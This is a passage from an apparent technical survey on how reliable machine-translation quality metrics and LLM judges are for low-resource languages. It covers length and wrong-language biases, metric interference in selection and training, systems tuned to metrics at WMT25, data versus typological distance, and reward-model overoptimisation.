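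| xCOMET XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The segment-level figures are not comparable with those from 2025, because WMT switched to a measure called Pairwise Difference Pearson. DiIanni and Deutsch explain in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that this measure is the Pearson correlation between differences in human scores and differences in metric scores, calculated over all pairs of translations of the same source.

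The new measure penalizes a judge less for ties between translations of similar quality, which may account for some of the improvement. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, still did worse than chrF under the new measure, while the 2026 models did much better. The measure also gives the most weight to pairs that people scored far apart, so a judge can do well on it and still be unreliable on close comparisons.

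The figures are averages over the eight translation directions that WMT (2026) asked entrants to prioritise. These include English to Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia with few speakers, but also Czech to German and Chinese to Japanese. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a correlation of 0.84 in seven directions and zero for English to Northern Sámi, its average would still be 0.735. The test also covered Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of Italy, but the averages exclude them because neither was a priority.

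The references were also weaker than in 2025. WMT planned to produce them by editing machine translations or by generating synthetic ones and choosing among them, instead of having people translate from scratch. This may have affected chrF and COMET-22, which rely on references, but not the LLM judges, which didn't use them.

### Disagreement among the newest judges

Recent LLM judges can still rank translation systems differently from one another in less-resourced languages. *Hy-MT3* reports scores from two such metrics for translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese. TransRubric, the Hunyuan team's own metric, uses two models to list the errors in a translation and give a score out of 100. The other, GEMBA, uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B here.

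On minority-language translation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in reasoning mode scores higher than the largest Hy-MT3 model on TransRubric (92.2 to 83.9) but lower on GEMBA (67.9 to 70.2). On translation among 33 mostly better-resourced languages, DeepSeek scores higher on both metrics. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also one of TransRubric's two judges, so self-preference may have contributed to its eight-point lead. The report includes no human ratings for the minority languages, so it is unclear which metric ranks the two models correctly.

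Scores can also match individual human judgments poorly in languages with plenty of data. The Hunyuan team asked ten professional annotators to score three translations of each of 217 texts, in both directions between Chinese and English. Their scores for a typical translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. Translation experts then revised the scores, and the team used the averages as the correct answers. TransRubric picked the better translation in 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, even though their own scores had gone into the answers.

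People evidently find it hard to rank similar translations even between Chinese and English. A low correlation between metric scores and human ratings in Marathi or Wolof may therefore be due as much to similar translations and noisy ratings as to the metric working poorly in that language. To separate these causes, researchers need at least two independent ratings of each translation and a comparison set from a better-resourced language whose translations vary in quality by a similar amount.

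## What do translation quality metrics reward besides quality?

Translation metrics can give high scores to fluent mistranslations, text in the wrong language, translations of a particular length, and systems tuned on the same metric or a related one. Human ratings in Swahili and Malayalam confirm that choosing translations by a single metric can make them worse. Researchers have measured length bias only in widely spoken languages, so its presence in low-resource languages is inferred.

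### Why selection magnifies a metric's errors

A bias that barely lowers a metric's correlation with human ratings can still make the metric unreliable for picking the best of many translations. Suppose that 5% of a model's translations into Kazakh come out as fluent Russian, and that a metric scores these above all others. The metric's score is badly wrong for only one output in 20. But among 26 candidates for the same text, the chance of at least one Russian translation is $1 - 0.95^{26}$, or about 74%, and a program that keeps the top-scoring candidate will choose a Russian one whenever there is one.

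Random errors are less harmful, but they make the gain from selection look larger than it is. If a score $s$ equals true quality $q$ plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q - \bar{q} \mid s] = r^2\,(s - \bar{s})$$

where the bars mark averages and $r$ is the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.45, only 20% of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. The winner is still better than average, so selection makes translations worse only when the errors favour some kind of bad output.

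Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, examined this problem while building reference translations for WMT26 without human translators. Seven models produced up to 26 candidates per document, and three QE metrics scored them. Across all candidates, the metrics' scores correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones.

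Kanojia and colleagues used WMT25 human ratings in seven translation directions to find out which metric to trust among good translations. For the best-rated translation of each paragraph, MetricX-24's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.50, xCOMET's at 0.17 and CometKiwi's at 0.07. These correlations compare translations of different paragraphs, so they don't directly test how well a metric chooses between translations of the same text. In pairwise comparisons, which come closer to testing this, the three metrics agreed with people only 56% to 58% of the time.

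### Length

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, define a QE metric's bias at length $l$ as

$$\text{Bias}(l) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\theta}(x,y) \mid \text{length} = l\big] - \theta$$

where $\hat{\theta}(x,y)$ is the metric's score for translation $y$ of source $x$, and $\theta$ is the true quality according to human assessors. To measure it, they needed texts of equal quality but different length, which they built in two ways.

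First, they took documents that professionals had translated and edited, and treated these translations as error-free. They scored the opening segment of one or two sentences, then the first two segments together, and so on up to the first five. An unbiased metric's score should stay the same as the passage grows.

Second, they had Qwen3.5-9B rephrase translations of the same source and kept pairs that a reference-based metric scored almost equally. Two professional annotators then compared each pair without being told which version was designated the shorter. The test used the 1,759 pairs that both judged equal in quality. The table shows the results, with scores on a 0–100 scale. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which the metric scored the shorter version higher, counting ties as half, so an unbiased metric would be at 50%.

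| Metric | Points lost from one segment to five | Shorter preferred, from English | Shorter preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8–8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 40.6% | 42.2% |

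The last four rows are LLM judges that list a translation's errors, and a formula calculates the score from that list. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so four extra segments of good translation lowered the MetricX score by as much as one or two minor errors would. Some of the smaller losses could reflect real errors, since even professional translations of long passages are rarely perfect, but Qwen3's losses of up to 13.5 points are too large to explain this way.

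Results on growing passages matter most when a fixed threshold decides what enters the training data, because long documents are more likely to fall below it. Results on paraphrase pairs matter for ranking candidates, and they are more mixed. Each average has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the preference for shorter text is clear for MetricX on translations from English and for CometKiwi on translations into English, but slight or absent elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly preferred longer versions.

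By the same DPO calculation as for translated wording, training on labels that favoured the shorter version 56.4% of the time could multiply a model's odds of producing that version rather than the longer one by about 13.

Zhang and colleagues attribute MetricX's penalty on longer passages to its training data, which contains few long translations without errors. Larger versions of the metric were no less biased. To correct the bias, they trained the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied the result by the length. This reduced the penalty on passages of more than three segments, and agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original metric's. Giving the metric a human reference translation also reduced the bias.

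The ten languages paired with English were German, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Portuguese, all in class 4 or 5 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme. The bias could be stronger in low-resource languages, where long, error-free translations are presumably even rarer in the training data. But the results vary too much between individual languages to support a prediction for a language such as Igbo.

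### Choosing translations with a metric

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples $n$ translations of a source $x$ and uses each one as a stand-in reference for the others. With a reference-based metric $M$, it keeps the translation with the best average score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x, y_i, y_j)$$

Reranking is simply best-of-$n$ with a QE metric as the scorer.

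*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested both methods in 14 translation directions, including English to Swahili, Igbo, Somali and Hausa, using 128 samples per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro. The paper compared the selected translations with those from greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable next token at each step without using a metric.

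Reranking translations with MetricX-QE improved their average MetricX-QE score from 1.16 to 0.35, where lower is better. Scores on related metrics also improved, from 1.58 to 0.90 on reference-based MetricX and from 82.3 to 84.4 on xCOMET-XXL, where higher is better. But chrF, which measures character overlap with a human reference, fell from 57.2 to 49.3.

Human raters settled the disagreement in six of the directions, marking errors in 400 segments for each. Selection by a single metric generally brought no improvement over greedy decoding, and in four cases it made translations significantly worse:

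- MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET, a metric for Indian languages, from English to Malayalam
- AfriCOMET-QE, a metric for African languages, from English to Swahili
- MetricX from Chinese to English

With 24 such comparisons, chance alone would probably have produced at most one significant loss. Two of the four losses involved metrics built for the languages in question, which suggests that specialised metrics can have this problem too.

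Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the metrics reward fluency more than accuracy. In one Chinese example, a seller tells a customer that an order hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. MBR decoding is especially prone to such errors when the metric doesn't use the source, as is the case with MetricX here, because a mistake shared by many samples then counts as agreement.

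Combining metrics was the remedy that worked. The program ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and kept the one with the best average rank. A mixture of learned and string-matching metrics produced significantly better translations than greedy decoding overall, and human raters ranked its translations first in every direction except English to Hindi.

The study doesn't show that metric bias is generally worse in low-resource languages. Among the translations that people rated, MetricX-QE's rank correlation with human scores was 0.17 for Swahili and 0.13 for Malayalam, but only 0.05 for German. Each translation had just one rater, and newer models may behave differently from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

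### Why a second metric may not reveal the problem

Developers often try to avoid this bias by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show why this may fail in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They use the term "metric interference" for any case in which a metric scores outputs that it or a related metric has influenced. The influence is direct when a metric is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect when it is used in training.

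In the indirect case, a metric selected 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and a small Gemma model was trained on them to translate. For English to Chinese, each QE metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But most metrics also scored models trained on filtered data above one trained on a random sample, and chrF rose from 24.4 to 26.6 with CometKiwi's selection. So filtering probably helped, though we can't tell from the scores which filter was best.

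Selecting translations directly with a metric distorted the scores more. MBR decoding with COMET raised a translation model's COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered its chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. The two metrics moved in opposite directions in about a third of segments. Selecting with BLEURT, another learned metric, also raised COMET scores relative to chrF, though less sharply. A developer who selects with one neural metric and checks with another may therefore measure a shared bias twice. A comparison with WMT24 human ratings for English to Chinese showed a similar distortion.

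Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. On translations that no metric selected, it learns to predict COMET's score from other metrics' scores. For selected translations, its prediction then replaces COMET's score. In 11 WMT24 language pairs, the main version hardly changed soft pairwise accuracy (0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for COMET). The gain was larger against strong competitors, from 0.678 to 0.685. The best variant reached 0.866 overall, but it needed human references, which many low-resource languages lack. Of the languages tested, Icelandic probably had the least data.

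### Systems tuned to metrics at WMT25

When Kocmi and colleagues, the WMT25 organisers, published their provisional ranking, they warned that metric bias might make it favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding. Shy-hunyuan-MT topped almost every list. Its developers had trained it by GRPO on scores from xCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The provisional ranking used a smaller xCOMET and the same judging method with different models.

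The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall in the human evaluation. In the automatic columns, the top system gets 1 and higher numbers are worse. The human scores are out of 100.

| English to | Shy, automatic | Gemini, automatic | Shy, human | Gemini, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
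| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was a strong system, and people preferred it to Gemini in Chinese, but its lead in automatic scores was misleading in the other four languages. The gap in human scores was wider in Icelandic than in Russian, but the automatic lead was also narrower in Icelandic, so the wider gap doesn't prove that the bias was stronger there. The Egyptian Arabic result has a different cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the automatic scores didn't penalise them for it.

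Bhojpuri was the only direction in which Shy-hunyuan-MT did not rank first in the automatic evaluation. The ranking there relied on chrF++ alone, which gave the system a poor rank of 11.5. Human raters also scored it poorly, at 1.7 on average. In Maasai, however, chrF++ ranked the system first, even though human raters scored it at 4.8, lower than the 9.8 they gave Gemini.

Such tuning also helps explain why COMET-22's system-level accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770 when Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been tuned on metrics. They kept mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, which they considered highly unlikely to have been tuned this way. MetricX-25-QE's accuracy also rose, from 0.681 to 0.747, while the figures for chrF and the GPT-4.1 judge changed by less than 0.01.

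This pattern fits metric bias, but the subset is not a random sample and differs from the full set in more than tuning. The systems in it seem to have been chosen by type, without checking how each developer trained them. Sentinel-cand, the baseline that does not use the source text, improved more than any other metric, from 0.572 to 0.684. Few developers are likely to have tuned a system on it directly, so its gain may come from its similarity to COMET, or the subset may be easier to rank by fluency. Some judges did much worse on the subset, including Command R7B, which fell from 0.568 to 0.478. The rise of 0.06 for COMET-22 is therefore only a rough estimate of the effect of tuning. It is also an average over 14 directions, which hides any difference between Bhojpuri and Czech.

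### Fluent text in a neighbouring language

The Kazakh example at the start of this section is close to what happened when Kanojia and colleagues selected their WMT26 references. They first combined the rankings of MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, then ran a language identifier on the 3,277 winners. It flagged 154 as being in the wrong language, although nine of these were Indonesian texts that it had mistaken for Malay. Most of the rest were in three languages that the study calls low-resource:

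| Target language | Winners | In the wrong language | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | Ukrainian |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | Russian |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | Russian |

The substitute language does not have to resemble the target language. Kazakh is a Turkic language and Armenian has its own alphabet, but both have a neighbouring language with far more training data.

Comparing the top three candidates with one another, as in MBR decoding, reduced the number of flagged documents only to 87. If several candidates are in Russian, they raise one another's scores. Penalising the wrong language directly worked better. Kanojia and colleagues standardised the MetricX scores within each document's pool and subtracted three times the language identifier's confidence that a candidate was in the wrong language. This reduced the count to zero and barely lowered MetricX scores,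 because the wrong-language winners had led by only small margins.

QE metrics don't reward every failure of this kind. In an experiment at WMT25, CometKiwi-XL gave human references an average score of 0.55 and untranslated copies of the source 0.23. A text that was half copied and half translated scored 0.38, about the same as the translated half alone.

Language identification also can't correct the other errors in selection. After the WMT26 human evaluation, Kanojia and colleagues grouped their references by the type of model that had written them. References from frontier models scored within two points of the strongest competing systems on a 100-point scale, while those from open translation models fell 14 to 17 points short. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on both groups of documents, so the second group was not harder to translate. The metrics had often ranked a better candidate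 below the one selected, possibly because developers had tuned the translation models on similar metrics.

The penalty depends on a language identifier that can recognise the target language. The one in this study covers 97 languages, but it confused Indonesian with Malay, so correct Indonesian translations were wrongly penalised. Developers working in smaller languages would need an identifier with wider coverage and would have to check that it can distinguish the target language from similar languages with more resources.

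## Is the cause scarce data or distance from English?

Scarce data probably does more harm than distance from English, but no study appears to have measured both effects on LLM judges or reward models. The best evidence comes from translation metrics, some of which improve sharply in a language once their underlying model has trained on text in it. If scarce data is the main cause, developers can address it by collecting more text and ratings.

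### Five possible causes

| Cause | How it could produce wrong scores | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Little pretraining text | The model can't tell good text from bad | More text |
| No human ratings | The model hasn't learned which errors matter to speakers | Ratings by speakers |
| Poor tokenisation | The model receives words as meaningless fragments | A new vocabulary |
| Unsupported script | The model receives unknown symbols or single bytes | A vocabulary that includes the script |
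| Grammatical distance | Patterns learned from English don't carry over | Text or ratings from a similar language |

These causes overlap. Developers build a tokeniser's vocabulary from training text, for example, so a language with little text usually gets poor tokenisation too.

### Measuring distance from English

Typological distance measures how much two languages differ in structure. Most studies take it from URIEL, a database of language features, such as whether the verb comes before the object. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) lists the six distances in URIEL: ancestry, geography, syntax, sound system, sound inventory, and an overall distance based on all the features.

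Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, used 103 features of grammar and word structure. They treated each language as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine distance between the lists $a$ and $b$:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A simplified example uses five features: verb before object, object before verb, prepositions, postpositions, and adjective before noun. English is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and Hindi is (0, 1, 0, 1, 1). Each language has three of these features and they share one, so the distance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. *DEPART* (2026), a study of gaps between languages, instead used the share of features that differ, which would be 0.8 here. Its version of URIEL also fills in missing features from similar languages, so the distance for a poorly documented language is partly a guess.

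Languages far from English often have little text as well. Reward models are generally more accurate on M-RewardBench in languages with more data, for instance, but many of those languages are also relatively close to English. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) puts the correlation between a language's share of training data and its distance at 0.89 for models trained mostly on English. When two causes correlate at $r$, the variance of each estimated effect in a regression grows by a factor of

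$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.89^2} \approx 4.8$$

A study would therefore need almost five times as many languages to reach the same precision. More test items per language would not solve the problem, because data volume and distance vary only between languages.

### Tokenisation and script

A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, mostly strings that are common in the training text. Frequent English words are usually a single piece. The Finnish word *taloissammekin* means "in our houses too" and combines *talo* (house), *-i-* (plural), *-ssa* (in), *-mme* (our) and *-kin* (too). A vocabulary built mainly from English might split it into *tal*, *ois*, *sam*, *mek* and *in*. The ending for "our" is then split across two pieces, so a judge could easily miss the error in a translation that had "your" instead.

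In the data of Enevoldsen and colleagues, fertility, the average number of tokens per word, has a correlation of 0.8 with typological distance. Some of the apparent harm from distance may therefore come from tokenisation. However, models with lower fertility in a language were not noticeably better at mathematics in that language. This is evidence against tokenisation as a major cause, although mathematics depends less on word endings than judging a translation does.

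A tokeniser can also recognise nearly all the tokens in a language it handles poorly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) examined XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), COMET's encoder. XLM-R's training text includes Hausa but not Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers, yet its tokeniser failed to recognise 4.67% of tokens in Hausa and only 0.33% in Fongbe. This is probably because the tokeniser breaks Fongbe into single characters, nearly all of which are in its vocabulary.

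Script alone doesn't explain the worst results. Fongbe uses the Latin alphabet, and Maithili, an Indian language in which several metrics do badly, uses the same script as Hindi. These cases don't show what happens when a model's vocabulary lacks the script altogether.

### When the encoder has never seen the language

An encoder still produces numbers for text in a language absent from its pretraining. Names, loanwords and words shared with a related language may keep some of their meaning, but the numbers for the rest of the text carry little information or reflect misleading associations from other languages. The scoring network on top turns these numbers into an ordinary-looking score, which doesn't show that the encoder represented the text poorly.

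Two studies tested the effect by changing the encoder while keeping the same human ratings for training. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (Wang, Adelani and colleagues, 2023) replaced XLM-R with a version adapted to 17 African languages. *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (Singh, Sai and colleagues, 2024) replaced XLM-R with IndicBERT v2, which covers 23 Indian languages. The table shows each metric's correlation with human scores for languages absent from both sets of training ratings.

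| Language | In XLM-R's training text | In the new encoder's | With XLM-R | With the new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | no | yes | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Yoruba | no | yes | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Hausa | yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Swahili | yes | yes | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Twi | no | no | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Maithili | no | yes | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Assamese | yes | yes | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kannada | yes | yes | 0.35 | 0.38 |
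| Punjabi | yes | yes | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The African figures are Spearman correlations and the Indian ones are Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which usually gives lower values.

Distance from English can't explain the gains, because changing the encoder doesn't change a language's grammar. The clearest case is Maithili, which is closely related to Hindi, one of the languages in the training ratings. With XLM-R as the encoder, Maithili still had the lowest correlation of the four Indian languages, while Kannada, from a different family, had the highest. With an encoder trained on Maithili, the two languages' correlations were level. The encoders also differ in size and training text, but correlations for the other three languages changed little, which suggests that coverage of Maithili accounts for most of the improvement.

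The African encoder also raised the correlations for Kikuyu and Luo by about 0.1, although it covers neither, so coverage is not the only factor. Perhaps the encoder had learned from related or neighbouring languages. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that adding related languages to the training data helps models in low-resource languages. Reliability may therefore depend on a language's distance from the nearest well-resourced language, which need not be English.

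The same experiments show that a metric can work in a language without training on human ratings from it, since the correlation in Swahili was 0.74. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), COMET and MetricX agreed with people better than string-matching metrics did, even though neither had trained on ratings of Esperanto. When Wang and colleagues added ratings for African languages, the rank correlation fell, but those ratings covered translations of only 99 source sentences, with one rater per translation. Ratings seem to help when there are far more of them, as with SSA-COMET.

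### Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Comparing related languages can keep grammar roughly constant. Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian belong to one family, but *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) places Estonian in a lower tier of XLM-R coverage than the other two.

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. The researchers reasoned that a judge that works equally well in each language should rank the models in much the same order. Comparing the rankings between languages, they report a Kendall's tau of at least 0.70 for grammar, readability and fluency, but −0.06 for coherence between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian.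 They conclude that judgments of coherence don't transfer even between related languages.

Their own average coherence scores contradict this:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

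The Estonian and Finnish rankings differ only in the order of the top two models. One of the 15 pairs of models is therefore reversed and the other 14 agree, so tau is (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. For the other two language pairs, tau is about 0.83. An appendix to the study also describes the coherence ranking as stable between Finnish and Hungarian.

The grammar scores are more relevant to the cause. All six models scored lower in Estonian than in Finnish or Hungarian. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 1.61 in Estonian and about 2.2 in the other two. The gap is consistent with an effect of scarce data, but it may only mean that the models write worse Estonian. Native speakers rated only the Estonian dialogues, so the study can't show whether the judge was also less accurate in Estonian.

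### Hindi and Telugu

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Yari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 metrics with human ratings in six Indian languages. For translation, the best metrics correlated most closely with human ratings in Telugu and least closely in Hindi, and LLM judges showed the same pattern. Both explanations predict the opposite, because Hindi has much more text than Telugu and, unlike Telugu, is distantly related to English.

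Some of this difference comes from the human ratings. The two raters' average scores correlated at 0.87 in Telugu but only 0.61 in Hindi. If two raters correlate at $r$, a perfect metric can correlate with their average at no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

The limit is 0.96 in Telugu and 0.87 in Hindi, so an equally good metric would have a correlation about a tenth lower in Hindi. The Hindi translations also received the highest ratings, which may have left smaller differences for the metrics to detect. But noise in the ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the Marathi raters agreed even less, at 0.44, and the metrics still did better in Marathi than in Hindi. The result is a reason not to infer a metric's accuracy from a language's resources, but it doesn't show that more data makes metrics worse.

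### Hausa and Fongbe

Adjovi and colleagues report that BLEU, chrF++ and TER have a rank correlation with human judgments of 1.0 in Fongbe, which XLM-R doesn't cover, and only 0.5 in Hausa, which it does. This isn't evidence against the importance of encoder coverage, because these metrics compare strings and use no encoder.

They also rest on only three translation systems and 50 sentences per language. Three systems can appear in only six orders, so a random ranking would match the human one perfectly one time in six. The rankings in the study don't even support the perfect score. In Fongbe, people ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first, GPT-4o Mini second and Claude Sonnet 4 third, while BLEU reversed the last two. With $d$ as the difference between a system's two ranks and $n$ as the number of systems, the correlation is

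$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 2}{3\times 8} = 0.5$$

This is the same as in Hausa. The BLEU ranking comes from a larger sample of 2,500 sentences, which may explain the discrepancy. In any case, people gave the last two systems almost identical scores, 1.05 and 1.03 out of 5.

COMET, which does use XLM-R, provides a better test. In Fongbe, it scored Qwen2.5-7B highest, although that model's output did so poorly on string-matching metrics that the researchers left it out of the human evaluation. It ranked Gemini, the raters' clear favourite, last. In Hausa, it correctly placed Qwen well below the others. The difference between the two languages fits the coverage explanation, but COMET also relies on reference translations, and some of the Fongbe references were corrupted or in the wrong language.

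### Regressions on data and distance

The regression by Enevoldsen and colleagues comes closest to separating the two causes, though it measures how well models solve school mathematics problems. Its 15 languages include Icelandic, Danish, Dutch, German and English, which are closely related but have very different amounts of text. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a language's web pages raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.77, while an increase of one standard deviation in distance from English lowered them by 0.25. For a problem that a model would solve half the time, the first change would raise the success rate to 68% and the second would lower it to 44%.

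Larger models and models that reason before answering had smaller gaps between languages with more and less data, but size and reasoning did little to reduce the effect of distance from English. If the same is true of judges, scarce data may matter less for the newest ones. The regression explained 92% of the variation in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation specific to particular pairings of model and language, so a developer still has to test each judge in the target language.

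*Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that both the amount of training data and distance from English affected translation quality. In one analysis, distance had a slightly larger coefficient in magnitude than training data (−0.017 and 0.013). The paper's measure of distance also includes geography and spelling, so this coefficient doesn't reflect grammar alone.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) used a task closer to judging, in which models had to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Across 101 languages, accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training text. But the regression behind that estimate did not include distance from English, which could account for some of the increase.

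Grammar directly affects string-matching metrics. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) found that their correlation with human ratings of summaries varied with a language's grammatical type, while learned metrics showed no such tendency. Exact matches are rarer in a language whose words take many endings. Scarce training data can't be the reason for the variation, because string matching involves no training.

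### A study that could settle it

To separate the causes for LLM judges, researchers would need several languages of each of four kinds, such as:

| | Much text | Little text |
|---|---|---|
| Close to English | Dutch, Swedish | Faroese, Luxembourgish |
| Far from English | Japanese, Korean | Tigrinya, Dzongkha |

At least two native speakers would choose the better answer in each pair, and the pairs would have to be about equally difficult in every language. The researchers could then fit

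$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{judge agrees with speakers}) = \alpha + \beta_1 \log(\text{text}) + \beta_2\,\text{distance} + u_{\text{language}} + v_{\text{judge}} + w_{\text{item}}$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ allow for languages, judges and items that are unusually easy or hard. The main regression should leave out fertility and how closely a model's internal representations match English. Scarce data and distance may do their damage through both, so including them would hide part of each effect. The second is the most consistent predictor of accuracy in *DEPART*, and closeness to English also influences which answers judges prefer.

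An experiment would give stronger evidence than a regression. Researchers could train an open judge on more text in one low-resource language and retest it on the same pairs. They could then add only human ratings, or change only the tokeniser, to test those explanations separately. The same speakers' choices could be used to score every version of the judge, so each further test would need computing time but no new annotation of the pairs.

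## What happens when a model is trained against an unreliable score?

Training against an unreliable score can improve a model, but it can also ruin it if the score overrates a particular kind of bad output. In the most detailed experiment, a translation model trained only on a quality estimation (QE) metric wrote in the wrong language over 90% of the time. Adding two checks made the same metric a useful reward, although human raters have confirmed the improvement in only two translation directions.

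### The gain from keeping the best of n

In best-of-$n$ selection, let $s$ be a response's score and $q$ its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average for its prompt. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, a response with score $s$ has an expected quality of $rs$. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{best}}] = r\,m_n, \qquad m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\phi(x)\,dx$$

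where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution with density $\phi$ and cumulative probability $\Phi$. The integral is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For eight responses, $m_n$ is 1.42, so a score with a correlation of 0.5 raises quality by 0.71 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.1 raises it by 0.14.

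Under the same assumption that score and quality are jointly normal, with correlation $r$, the score ranks two random responses correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the connection between correlation and accuracy to study how much a reward model improves response quality.

| Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain from best of 8 | Gain from best of 128 |
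|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.71 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The three QE metrics that Kanojia and colleagues tested agreed with people on 56% to 58% of pairs, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.25. Using such a metric to choose the best of eight translations would raise quality by about 0.3 standard deviations. Improving the metric would help more than sampling more translations, since a correlation of 0.5 with eight samples brings a larger gain than a correlation of 0.25 with 128.

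Every gain in the table is positive, so even a weak score would do no harm on average if this assumption held.

### Why the formula understates the danger

That is not what happens under strong optimisation. In an experiment with English prompts, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-$n$, the large model's score followed the curve

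$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't produce such a fall, so some of the highest-scoring responses must be overrated for another reason.

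They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, regardless of model size. Newer base models may need fewer, but many low-resource languages have no human comparisons.

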